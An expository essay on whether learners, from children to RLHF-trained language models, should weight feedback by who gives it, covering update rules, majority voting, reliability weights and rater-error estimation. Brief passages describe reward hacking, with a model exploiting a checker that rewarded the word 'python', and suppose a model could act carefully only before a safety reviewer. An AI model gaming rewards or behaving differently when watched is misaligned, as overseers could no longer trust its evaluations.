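# Whether learners should weight reinforcement by the identity of its source

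## What it means to weight reinforcement by its source

Reinforcement is a reward, punishment, praise or rebuke that changes how likely a learner is to repeat what it did. Theories of reinforcement usually describe the signal and leave out the sender. A child who has just finished a drawing might hear "well done" from her mother, from a stranger on the next park bench, or from a tablet that plays the words because somebody out of sight has pressed a button. If the sound is identical in all three cases, a standard reinforcement learner would change by the same amount in each. Most people would expect the child's response to depend on the source, and many would think it should.

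The source of a piece of feedback is the person or system that gives it. In source weighting, the identity of the source changes how much, or what, the learner learns from the feedback. Several mechanisms fit this definition, and they lead to different behaviour.

### The basic update

The usual formal account gives the learner a running estimate of how good an action is, which it corrects after every outcome:

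Q ← Q + a(r − Q)

Q is the learner's current estimate of the reward from the action, and r is the reward just received. The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old Q. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, which is positive when the reward is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the learner corrects. Suppose the child expects 0.6 from showing somebody a drawing, and "well done" is worth 1. The prediction error is 0.4, and with a learning rate of 0.2 her estimate rises to 0.68. With a rate of 0 her estimate would never change, and with a rate of 1 it would always equal the latest reward. Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017), in *Developmental Changes in Learning*, work through the same calculation with ice cream and add a term for future rewards, which is zero when nothing follows the action.

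The rule has no term for where r came from, and psychologists have applied it directly to social events. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, describe studies in which the prediction error concerns whether another person likes the participant, or whether the participant's choice helped somebody. They add that the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracks both social and non-social prediction errors. This is consistent with a single updating mechanism for praise and money, but it doesn't establish how large r is when the child's mother is speaking, or whether the same learning rate applies to her.

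### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, raises the same question on a larger scale. Human raters compare answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers in place of the raters. The usual formula gives the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. An algorithm then trains the policy, the model's rule for turning prompts into answers, to earn high scores without straying too far from its starting point. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, adds that when several raters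 judge the same output, someone must merge their verdicts before fitting the reward model, for instance by majority rule. The signal that reaches the policy no longer identifies the raters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the standard formula also assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, so a label counts the same whoever gave it. In this plain form, RLHF is a source-blind learner, meaning that it updates in the same way on identical signals, whoever sent them.

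### Identity in the reward or in the learning rate

The simplest way to include identity is to let it change the reward, r. The child may enjoy her mother's praise more than the stranger's, so that r is 1 for her mother's and 0.25 for the stranger's. Identity can also set the learning rate, in which case the child might enjoy both remarks equally but still revise her estimate more after her mother's.

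*Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) separated reward sensitivity from learning rate to study depression. In its model, sensitivity multiplies the reward alone, while the learning rate multiplies the whole prediction error. Sensitivity therefore determines where the estimate ends up, and the learning rate determines how fast it gets there. The two are hard to tell apart because a learner who feels rewards weakly and a learner who updates slowly make similar choices, so the study pooled 392 experimental sessions to distinguish them. Depression mainly lowered reward sensitivity, whereas a low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on the dopamine system, mainly affected the learning rate, which shows that the two can vary separately in people. An experiment that reports only that children "learned more" from one person than from another has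 not shown which of the two differed.

When two sources disagree, the difference also affects where the estimate settles. Suppose source A always gives +1 for some action and source B always gives −1, equally often and in random order. A learner that treats them alike settles around 0, the average. If the learner uses a learning rate of 0.2 for A and 0.05 for B, the estimate Q settles around the point where the upward and downward pulls balance. There, 0.2(1 − Q) = 0.05(1 + Q), so Q = 0.6. If the learner instead keeps one learning rate and scales B's reward to a quarter of its size, the estimate settles around 0.375, the average of 1 and −0.25.

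| Rule | A and B equally often | B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward size, same learning rate | 0 | −1 |
| Learning rate 0.2 for A, 0.05 for B | 0.6 | −1 |
| B's reward scaled to a quarter | 0.375 | −0.25 |

Scaling the reward protects the learner permanently, while a low learning rate for B only delays the effect. If A leaves (right-hand column), the learner with a low rate for B still ends up at −1, as discouraged as if it had given B full weight from the start. Closing half the gap takes about fourteen rebukes at a rate of 0.05, compared with about three at a rate of 0.2.

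Two ways of ignoring B completely also give different estimates. With a learning rate of 0 for B, only A's feedback changes the estimate, which goes to 1. With a reward of 0 from B, the estimate goes only to 0.5, because the learner still counts each of B's remarks as an occasion on which nothing good happened.

Verbal descriptions can obscure which rule a model uses. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2026) describes greater learning from credible sources, but its equation multiplies the feedback by a separate factor for each source and uses the same forgetting rate for all of them. This is mathematically the same as changing the size of the reward according to its source.

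### Identity in what the signal means

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that people mostly treat praise as a message about whether an action is right, rather than as something to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dog called Fido, the running example in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. Fido's owner wants him to walk up the path to the house, and she gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido takes the biscuits as signs of the right route, he will go indoors, but if he tries to get as many biscuits as possible, he will walk back and forth along the path for ever, because each time he retreats he can get more biscuits for coming forward again.

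When researchers had people train virtual dogs, the trainers kept giving rewards that a dog could exploit if it only tried to maximise them. They taught as if the dog would understand them. Adults seem to expect learners to understand punishment in the same way. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports experiments in which people expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one.

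A learner that reads feedback in this way infers the teacher's aim from the remark. For each behaviour the teacher might want, it estimates how likely such a teacher would be to give this feedback, then multiplies that by how plausible the aim was beforehand. The teacher's identity affects the first factor. "Well done" conveys very little from a grandfather who praises every drawing, while a nod conveys a lot from a coach who hardly ever speaks. Praise from a rival may even count against the move it praises. The same words can therefore raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. If A praises only good work and B scolds everybody for everything, a learner that has noticed this will discard B's remarks and settle near 1. To justify how much it discounts a source, the learner needs some measure of how often that source is right, and the formulas for that belong to the case for reliability.

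### Identity in what changes: methods or goals

Feedback can change what a learner believes will work or what the learner wants. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, distinguish these using a transition function and a reward function. The transition function represents beliefs about what leads to what, for example that opening the fridge yields chocolate with probability 0.9. The reward function represents how desirable each outcome is in itself, say 10 for chocolate and 0 for standing in the kitchen. Learning about means changes the transition function, and acquiring a new end changes the reward function.

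Ho and MacGlashan give the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. She might share to get the praise. She might conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships, in which case she has learned a method. Or she might come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, which gives her a new goal. Her behavior looks the same in all three cases while her father is in the room. Once he stops commenting, she gradually stops sharing if she only wanted praise. If she learned a method, she continues until she finds from experience that it doesn't work. If she gained a new goal, she continues regardless and may look for new ways to share.

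The same holds in the numerical example. If both sources stop responding and silence counts as a reward of 0, every rule in the table brings the estimate back to 0. But if drawing itself has become worth 0.5 to the child, the estimate settles at 0.5 with nobody watching.

Learners can acquire new rewards of this kind. Rigoli and Lennon describe an experiment in which a plastic disc did not improve the performance of three- to five-year-olds until they had watched other children receive one, after which it worked as a reward. But letting other people alter a learner's goals is risky. Ho and colleagues observe that a learner free to redefine its own rewards may cut the link between what it enjoys and what helps it survive. They suggest that children might be disposed to trust particular partners, such as parents, to teach them what to find rewarding. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI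 research, reserved changes of goal for attachment figures, the people with whom a child has formed a lasting bond. Standard RLHF, by contrast, lets every anonymous rater influence the goal, because each comparison goes into the reward model, which defines what the training aims at.

### What identity may stand for

Suppose the child does give her mother's praise more weight. Her mother differs from the stranger on the bench in several ways. She has seen the earlier drawings, so she may judge this one more accurately. She also wishes the child well, has some standing in the child's eyes, and shares a history with her. These traits usually occur together, but not always. A devoted mother may know nothing about chess, and a rival may judge a move perfectly while hoping that the player loses. A learner that weights praise by the source's accuracy should discount the mother on chess but keep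 listening to her about drawing, while one that weights it by the relationship will give her praise equal weight on both.

Coyne's analysis of raters relies on the same distinction. Developers may treat raters as an extension of themselves, whom they can overrule at will. They may treat raters as evidence, in which case a rater counts because of what she says and whether it matches some independent standard. Or they may grant raters authority, in which case people count because of who they are. Developers who treat raters as evidence about facts should look for expertise and can read disagreement as a sign of error. If they grant raters authority, they need a random or representative sample and should expect disagreement. A rater's identity matters in itself only when raters have authority. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has authority, but thinks that a representative group could acquire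 some if the developers consent to it.

A learner can also use a source's identity as a summary of its experience with similar sources. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 participants, which found that people learn from reward which social features, such as another person's success, mark somebody worth learning from. Such a learner may seem to respond to who is speaking when it is responding to how well learning from similar people has worked before. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to vary the person and the track record separately.

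### Instruction, testimony and imitation

Other people also teach without reinforcement, for example by giving instructions before the learner acts, and a learner may weight sources differently for instruction than for reinforcement. Bolenz and colleagues explain that, in the update rule, a friend's recommendation can start the estimate for an untried ice cream at 0.8 instead of 0. It can also enlarge the gains and shrink the losses in later updates that follow the recommended choice. They describe a study in which inaccurate instructions biased adults' estimates, while children and adolescents relied on their own experience. That result does not imply that children discount praise. It also cannot show whether learners treat parents and strangers differently, because the instructions appeared on a screen and the experimenters did not vary who gave them. Bolenz and colleagues propose varying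 the source, with a separate bias parameter for a relative, a friend and a stranger.

Testimony is a claim that the hearer may believe or doubt. "The judges gave your drawing first prize" is testimony, while the pleasure of hearing "well done" is reinforcement, and a single sentence can supply both. The experiments by Vidal-Perez and colleagues are a borderline case. Computerised agents told participants whether a slot machine had paid out, and sometimes lied, but the participants' bonus depended on the true outcomes. The agents were reporting rewards, so discounting a liar's feedback was largely a matter of deciding what to believe.

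Imitation requires no feedback to the learner at all. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, let people watch another player's choices without seeing the results, and compared three accounts of what watching does. It might nudge the observer's next choice and leave the estimates alone, or lead the observer to work out what the other player values. The account that fitted best was a third, in which the observed choice directly raises the observer's own estimate:

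Q(d) ← Q(d) + αᵢ[1 − Q(d)]

Here d is the action that the other player chose and αᵢ is a learning rate for imitation. This is the ordinary update with the reward set to 1. Participants copied a player who picked the better option 80 per cent of the time, and did not copy one who picked it 20 per cent of the time. Watching a skilled person do something could therefore change Q in the same way as being praised by her for doing it. In an experiment on source weighting, researchers have to leave out the demonstration before they can attribute the change to the praise.

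## The case for treating identical signals alike

Reinforcement learning algorithms ignore the source of a reward by default, partly because a rule with no term for the source is simpler. There are also arguments that ignoring the source is the right choice.

### Correcting the reward instead of the learner

In the standard formalism, the reward defines the goal. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, count everything the learner cannot change at will as part of its environment, including the calculation of the reward, even when it happens inside an animal's body. Designers use the reward to specify what they want. A chess program should earn reward only for winning, because a program that also earned it for taking pieces might take pieces and lose the game. Sutton and Barto also suggest giving a robot a negative reward when somebody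 yells at it. If the designer thinks a passer-by's yell means nothing, she can set the reward for it to 0 without changing the robot's learning rule.

On this view, a designer who doubts a source has found a mistake in the reward and should fix it there. Changing the learning rate may only delay the harm, as it did with B's rebukes in the earlier example.

If the designer knows how often a source errs, she can calculate the correction. Suppose a checker gives answers 1 or 0, and it passes 10 per cent of wrong answers and fails 20 per cent of right ones. Wrong answers then earn 0.1 on average and right answers 0.8, so the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.7. Writing ρ₊ for the share of wrong answers that pass and ρ₋ for the share of right answers that fail, the correction is:

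corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

A pass now counts as about 1.29 and a fail as about −0.14, which brings the averages back to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) uses "surrogate rewards" of this kind in existing learning algorithms. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They estimated how often a reward model gave the wrong verdict and corrected the training signal before each update. Accuracy was up to 6.7 percentage points higher on maths tasks and 1.5 points higher on code than without the correction.

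Identity still matters. If a careful rater and a careless one both supply rewards, the designer needs separate error rates for each and has to know which of them gave each reward. The argument is about where to apply a source weight, and it leaves open whether all sources deserve the same one. It also assumes that a designer outside the learner can edit the reward, so it doesn't cover cases like a child's enjoyment of a stranger's praise, which nobody can edit.

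A further assumption is that one number can express the goal. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what goals must be like for this to be true, without affirming or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot represent goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. For example, a girl may want her mother's approval and her coach's but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other, so a designer who combines the two in a single reward has to choose that rate for her.

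### Treating the source as part of the situation

A learner can respond to its sources without having a special rule for them. In the full version of reinforcement learning, it keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, where the state is what it observes before acting. Sutton and Barto require the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If a child's mother praises only careful drawings while a stranger praises anything, it matters who is in the room, and the state should include it. The ordinary update then produces these estimates, with the same learning rate throughout:

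| Who is present | Careful drawing | Scribble |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 1 | 0 |
| Stranger | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody | no feedback | no feedback |

If the mother and the stranger had the same standards, the learner's separate records for them would converge, and it would learn that identity makes no difference. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) suggests that language models may similarly come to favour reliable written sources without a rule that tells them to.

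Some small experiments from the 1960s show children learning in this way. In *Adults as discriminative stimuli for different reinforcement contingencies with retarded children* (1969), Redd and Birnbrauer had one adult give food and praise for playing, while a second gave rewards at fixed intervals whatever the children did. Later, the two children studied individually began to play when the first adult came in, but the second adult's arrival had no effect. When the adults swapped roles, the children's responses switched too, so the adults' sex, familiarity and status mattered less than what they rewarded.

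*Effects of Mixed Reinforcement Contingencies on Adults' Control of Children's Behavior* (Redd, 1969) included an adult who sometimes rewarded cooperative play and sometimes gave rewards regardless of what the children did. His presence alone did not prompt the two boys to play together, but they did so when he withheld rewards and stayed inactive when he gave them freely. The boys had apparently learned which of his actions mattered, a distinction that a single weight for each adult could not capture.

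The weakness of this approach is that good behaviour may depend on who is present. Stokes, Baer and Jackson (1974), in *Programming the Generalization of a Greeting Response in Four Retarded Children*, taught children living in an institution to wave hello. When one experimenter did all the training, the children usually didn't wave to the more than 20 other staff members. After a second experimenter joined in, three greeted staff at high rates, over periods of one to six months. The fourth did so after a second round with the original trainer, so an additional source is not always necessary. All these studies involved a handful of children with intellectual disabilities, so they cannot show how often other children tie a habit to one adult.

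The bottom row of the table, where the child is alone, is harder to settle. If silence counts as 0, both estimates shrink towards 0 once she is often alone, and she has no reason to draw carefully. If she has never been alone before, she has to generalise from another row. Her mother's row favours careful drawing and the stranger's row favours neither careful nor careless drawing, but the update rule doesn't determine which row to use. A language model could have the same problem if its prompt revealed who would score the answer. It could learn to be cautious for a safety reviewer and careless for everybody else.

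In ordinary RLHF, the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. Without that information, it cannot adapt the answer to the rater and can only learn what pleases raters on average.

### Averaging out independent errors

Averaging raters' judgments can make them more reliable. Suppose three raters each choose the better of two answers 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so a simple majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. This rises to 83.7 per cent with five such raters and 90.1 per cent with nine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the general result to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. If voters are independent and each have the same probability of being right, above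 one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the group grows.

Equal weights are the best possible here. If both answers were equally plausible beforehand, a vote from a rater who is right 70 per cent of the time multiplies the odds in favour of her choice by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Each vote has the same effect, so the answer with more votes is always more probable. Giving rater A slightly more weight changes nothing, because B and C can still outvote her together. If A has enough weight to overrule both, the group's accuracy drops from 78.4 per cent to A's own 70 per cent.

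In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan consider when a group benefits from adding two members of varying skill. One sufficient condition is that the newcomers' best weights add up to more than the best weight of any existing member. This always holds when the newcomers and existing members are equally skilled, because they all have the same best weight and the newcomers have two of them combined.

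A learner that receives one signal at a time can also average out errors by making many small updates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language models trained with rewards from faulty automatic checkers, and finds that random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its score on a standard set of maths problems still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent when the rewards were correct. Errors at that rate shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers to a fifth, but right answers still earn more. But this tolerance varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, collapsed when researchers reversed 30 per cent of the rewards, although the same calculation predicts only slower learning.

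### Leaving identity out of the records

A source-blind learner doesn't need to know who gave which verdict, so developers don't have to keep that information. Liu and colleagues include metadata about raters among the sensitive data on which RLHF often relies, and warn that the trained model may also leak private information. The concern is greater when the questions are personal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset for which 3,603 people in five countries talked to a model about something related to their values. The median participant made 67 comparisons. Source weighting requires only a code for each person, not a name, but 67 opinions under one code could still help somebody identify that person. But developers who discard the codes can't later find a rater who clicked at random or tried to manipulate the model.

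Ignoring identity also means that developers don't have to estimate each rater's accuracy, which they could get wrong. Suppose they test the three 70 per cent raters on ten questions with known answers. By luck, A gets nine right while B and C get six each. Such scores are ordinary, since about one such rater in eight would get exactly nine right and one in five exactly six. If the developers treat these scores as the raters' true accuracy, A's vote is worth odds of 9 to 1, while B's and C's votes together are worth only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. A would then overrule the other two every time, and the developers would lose the whole benefit of having three raters. Longer tests make this mistake less likely, but equal weights avoid it without any testing.

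### What RLHF practice assumes

Standard RLHF assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. Liu and colleagues warn that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the reward model. *PEBS* (2026) gives the example of raters who use a 0-to-100 scale differently, so that a model fitted to their pooled scores describes an average rater who matches none of them.

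Many methods also ignore how far raters agreed. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that existing methods treat an answer that won by three votes to two the same as one that won by five to none. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), this assumes that merging conflicting verdicts recovers the true signal.

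Developers often have little choice but to treat identical labels alike, because of the data available to them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that RLHF datasets typically contain prompts, candidate answers and a label for the preferred answer, often with a timestamp. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, is more detailed, with four annotations for each comparison and a way to group them by rater. But the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one of the four, picked at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". If only one rater judges each pair, no majority vote can correct her errors. They can average out only when developers fit the reward model, across different raters' verdicts on similar answers.

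Some datasets do support the study of differences between people. Besides Community Alignment, Liu and colleagues describe PRISM, which covers 1,500 participants in 75 countries and records their demographic attributes. Developers may also take identity into account before training starts. Coyne lists the choices they face, including what qualifications to require and whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected responses. Removing a rater gives her a weight of 0, even if the algorithm that learns from the remaining raters is source-blind. Coyne finds that developers make these choices in strikingly different ways and often leave their reasons partly or wholly unstated.

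### Conditions for equal treatment

Equal treatment is justified if the sources have similar reliability, make independent errors and apply a shared standard. Their reliability can differ somewhat. If two of three independent raters are each correct 70 per cent of the time, a simple majority remains the best rule until the third rater's accuracy exceeds about 84 per cent. Above that, the third rater's judgement should override the other two.

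Independence is harder to secure, because people who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes if they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0 per cent, barely above its best member's 71.8. Its nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. Weighting the judges by accuracy would have helped little. Across all the datasets Kohli tested, established ways of combining votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent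 performance, even with access to the correct answers.

Shared errors are worse if the learner can exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker wrongly rewarded the word "python" in answers to arithmetic problems. The model's final accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a sound checker. A model could exploit a group of raters in the same way if they all fell for the same flattering phrase, however many raters there were.

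Condorcet's theorem requires a shared standard, because raters can be "right 70 per cent of the time" only if there is a correct answer. Participants in Community Alignment were asked for their own opinions and given no rubric, so two of them could disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose 60 per cent of raters like short answers and 40 per cent like long ones. The standard formula gives short answers a lead of about 0.41, and training then favours short answers for everybody. The lead would be the same if all the raters liked short answers but picked the wrong one 40 per cent of the time, so distinguishing the two cases requires a record of who chose what, not just pooled labels. People who like long answers will keep choosing them, while careless raters' choices will vary.

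## The case for weighting sources by their reliability

Giving every source an equal vote is the best rule only when the sources are about equally accurate. When they differ, a learner that knows how accurate each source is can do better by giving more weight to the more accurate ones, and probability theory determines how much weight each should get.

### How much a verdict is worth

Suppose a child has no idea beforehand whether her drawing is good, so "good" and "bad" are equally likely. A source with accuracy p gives the right verdict with probability p, whichever verdict is right. That source says "good" with probability p if the drawing is good and with probability 1 − p if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, hearing "good" multiplies the odds that the drawing is good by p/(1 − p), and hearing "bad" divides them by the same number. If the sources err independently, the learner can multiply all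 these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each source a weight:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The learner adds w for every "good", subtracts it for every "bad", and concludes that the drawing is good if the total is positive.

| Accuracy | "Good" multiplies the odds by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
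| 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |

A source that is right 50 per cent of the time says "good" about bad drawings as often as about good ones, so its verdict doesn't change the odds that a drawing is good. Below 50 per cent, the weight becomes negative. A source that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten, provided the learner believes the opposite of what the first source says.

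Nitzan and Paroush derived this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which deals with groups whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to see how to reach it. One of its examples is a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel. A short proof by Berend and Kontorovich in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows why no other rule is more likely to give the right answer. Once the votes are in, either everybody who said "good" was right and the rest were wrong, or the reverse. The weighted total is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of these two cases, so its sign always shows which case is more likely.

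The proof assumes that the sources err independently and that both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. The second assumption is easy to drop. If only one drawing in five is good, the learner starts from odds of 1 to 4 instead of even odds. Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the only truly restrictive condition.

### One accurate source against two weak ones

Suppose a source with 90 per cent accuracy says that a drawing is good, and two sources with 60 per cent accuracy say that it is bad. Adding the log-odds gives 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.39, or odds of 4 to 1, so the drawing is good with probability 0.8, whereas a simple majority vote would label it bad.

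To compute a reward for the ordinary update rule, the learner can count a good drawing as +1 and a bad one as −1 and take the expected value, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A learner that ignores the source would average the three verdicts, get −0.33, and become less likely to repeat a drawing that was probably good.

Over many drawings, the weighted rule is right 90 per cent of the time, because the accurate source's weight is larger than the other two combined and so she always decides the verdict. A simple majority is right 79.2 per cent of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that all three are right (0.9 × 0.36 = 0.324), that she and exactly one of the others are right (0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432), and that she is wrong and both of the others are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036). The weak sources still affect how confident the learner should be. If both agree with the accurate source, the probability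 that she is right rises to 0.95, and if both disagree, it falls to 0.8.

The same weights work for a learner that chooses among actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez used simulated trainers to tell a program whether its moves in a small game of Pac-Man were right or wrong. If a trainer with accuracy 0.8 has approved of a move three more times than she has disapproved of it, her feedback multiplies the odds of that move by 4³ = 64, compared with a move she hasn't judged. The program combines this with what it has learned from the points it scores in the game. Once the program had worked out how often each trainer was right, a trainer who was right 20 per cent of the time proved about as useful as one who was right 80 per cent.

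However, negative weights can fail when the sources are people. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) point out in *Towards Group Learning* that someone who knows her vote counts backwards might reverse it. A cautious learner can set the minimum weight at 0, but it would then ignore such a source and learn nothing from her mistakes.

### Getting the accuracy wrong

All this assumes that the learner knows p, and a mistake about it can make weighting worse than a simple majority vote. Suppose the source believed to be 90 per cent accurate is really guessing. The weighted rule still follows her every time, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, while a simple majority of the same three sources would be right 60 per cent of the time. The weighted rule is more accurate than the majority only if her true accuracy is above about 69 per cent.

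Some mistakes about reliability do much less harm. Abramowitz and Mattei consider five experts with accuracies of 60, 60, 60, 70 and 90 per cent. The group is right 90 per cent of the time with the best weights and 82 per cent with equal weights. Abramowitz and Mattei then let a judge who is right only 60 per cent of the time set the weights, using how often she expects to agree with each expert as her estimate of that expert's accuracy. She therefore puts the best expert's accuracy at 58 per cent and the weakest experts' at 52. Her weights are far too small, but only their relative sizes matter, and the group is still right 89.8 per cent of the time. She ranks the experts correctly, whereas the learner in the earlier example ranks a guesser highest.

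The gain from weighting also depends on how much the sources differ. Abramowitz and Mattei report simulations by Baharad and colleagues in which the best weights did little better than equal ones when experts' accuracies came from a bell-shaped distribution. The case for weighting is therefore strongest when a few sources are much better or much worse than the rest.

A learner that is unsure of p should allow for its uncertainty. Berend and Kontorovich show how, for a learner that has checked each source on some questions. Suppose a source has given c right answers and e wrong ones, and that what the learner believed beforehand is equivalent to having seen g right answers and b wrong ones. The best weight is then:

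w = ln((g + c) / (b + e))

When a source has a short record, its weight depends mostly on the imaginary answers, so sources about whom the learner had the same prior beliefs get nearly the same weight. Statisticians call this shrinkage. As real answers accumulate, the weight approaches the one that matches the source's actual reliability.

This deals with the problem of the three 70 per cent raters who scored nine, six and six on a ten-question test. Taken at face value, those scores let rater A overrule the other two. Suppose instead that the developers start each rater with the equivalent of 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, because raters of this kind usually get about 70 per cent right. A's vote then has odds of 23/7, or about 3.3, and B's and C's votes each have odds of 20/10, or 2. B and C have combined odds of 2 × 2 = 4, so they can outvote A, which is the right result. If A had scored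 90 out of 100 and the others 60, the same formula would give her odds of 6.5 against their combined 2.6, and she would rightly prevail.

Shrinkage also prevents infinite weights. A source who has been right three times out of three has a measured accuracy of 100 per cent, so the unadjusted formula would let her overrule any number of ordinary sources. If the learner starts with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, her record becomes four right and one wrong, and her vote is worth odds of 4 to 1.

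Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five experts whose accuracies could lie anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. The formula with imaginary answers beat the alternatives regardless of how many test answers were available for each expert. The unadjusted log-odds rule needed about 60 test answers per expert on average before it overtook a cruder rule that weights each expert by measured accuracy minus one half. However, the imaginary answers matched the distribution from which the accuracies were drawn, which a real learner would have to guess.

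### Test questions

The most direct way to measure a source's accuracy is to mix questions with known answers into her ordinary work without telling her which they are. Each test question takes time she could have spent on a useful one. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out how many test questions to give people who estimate quantities such as prices. If the tests are the only basis for scoring workers, the best number is roughly proportional to the square root of the total number of questions each worker answers. For a worker who answers 100 questions, their formulas give between 9 and 15 tests, depending on whether workers differ in how far they err in one direction, how erratic they are, or both.

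Test questions are harder to write for language models than for labelling photographs. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, observe that a photograph usually has a correct label, while two careful people may prefer different answers to the same prompt. They recommend test questions that have a nearly certain better answer and look like all the others, so that raters cannot save their effort for the tests. In their experiments with paid raters, such questions were better at revealing how people behaved than the usual attention checks, which tell the rater to pick a particular option.

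One of their models also shows that a single accuracy figure can combine skill and effort. For example, a rater might be right 90 per cent of the time when she pays attention, but click at random on half the questions. Her overall accuracy would be 70 per cent, the same as that of a diligent but less skilled rater. Her accuracy could rise suddenly if she started to concentrate, so an old record is a less reliable guide to her accuracy than to the diligent rater's.

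### Estimating reliability without known answers

Often nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied this problem in medical records, where different doctors may record different things about the same patient and the truth is unavailable. In their method, the learner starts with a rough guess at the answers and uses it to estimate how accurate each source is. It then uses those estimates to work out the probable answers, and repeats the two steps.

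In the following table, five sources judge six drawings as good (+) or bad (−). For simplicity, each source is as accurate on good drawings as on bad ones, and each drawing is equally likely to be good or bad before it is judged.

| Drawing | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Probability of "good" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | + | 0.98 |
| 2 | − | − | − | + | − | − | 0.02 |
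| 3 | + | + | + | + | − | + | 0.98 |
| 4 | − | − | + | − | + | − | 0.07 |
| 5 | + | + | + | − | + | + | 0.98 |
| 6 | − | − | + | + | + | + | 0.24 |

The learner begins by treating the majority verdict as true. A and B each match it on five of the six drawings, so their estimated accuracy is 0.83 and a vote from either is worth odds of 5 to 1. C, D and E each match it on four, which gives an accuracy of 0.67 and odds of 2 to 1.

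The expectation step uses these figures to calculate the probability of each verdict. For drawing 6, the verdicts from C, D and E multiply the odds of "good" by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, while those from A and B divide them by 5 × 5 = 25. The resulting odds are 0.32, or a probability of 0.24, so the learner now favors the minority verdict.

The maximisation step then chooses the accuracies that best fit these probabilities. Sources get partial credit for their answers, so C's "good" for drawing 6 counts as 0.24 of a right answer. The estimated accuracies of A and B rise to 0.93, while those of C and E fall to 0.55 and D's falls to 0.53. The learner repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A and B would approach 1, and the other three would approach 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing.

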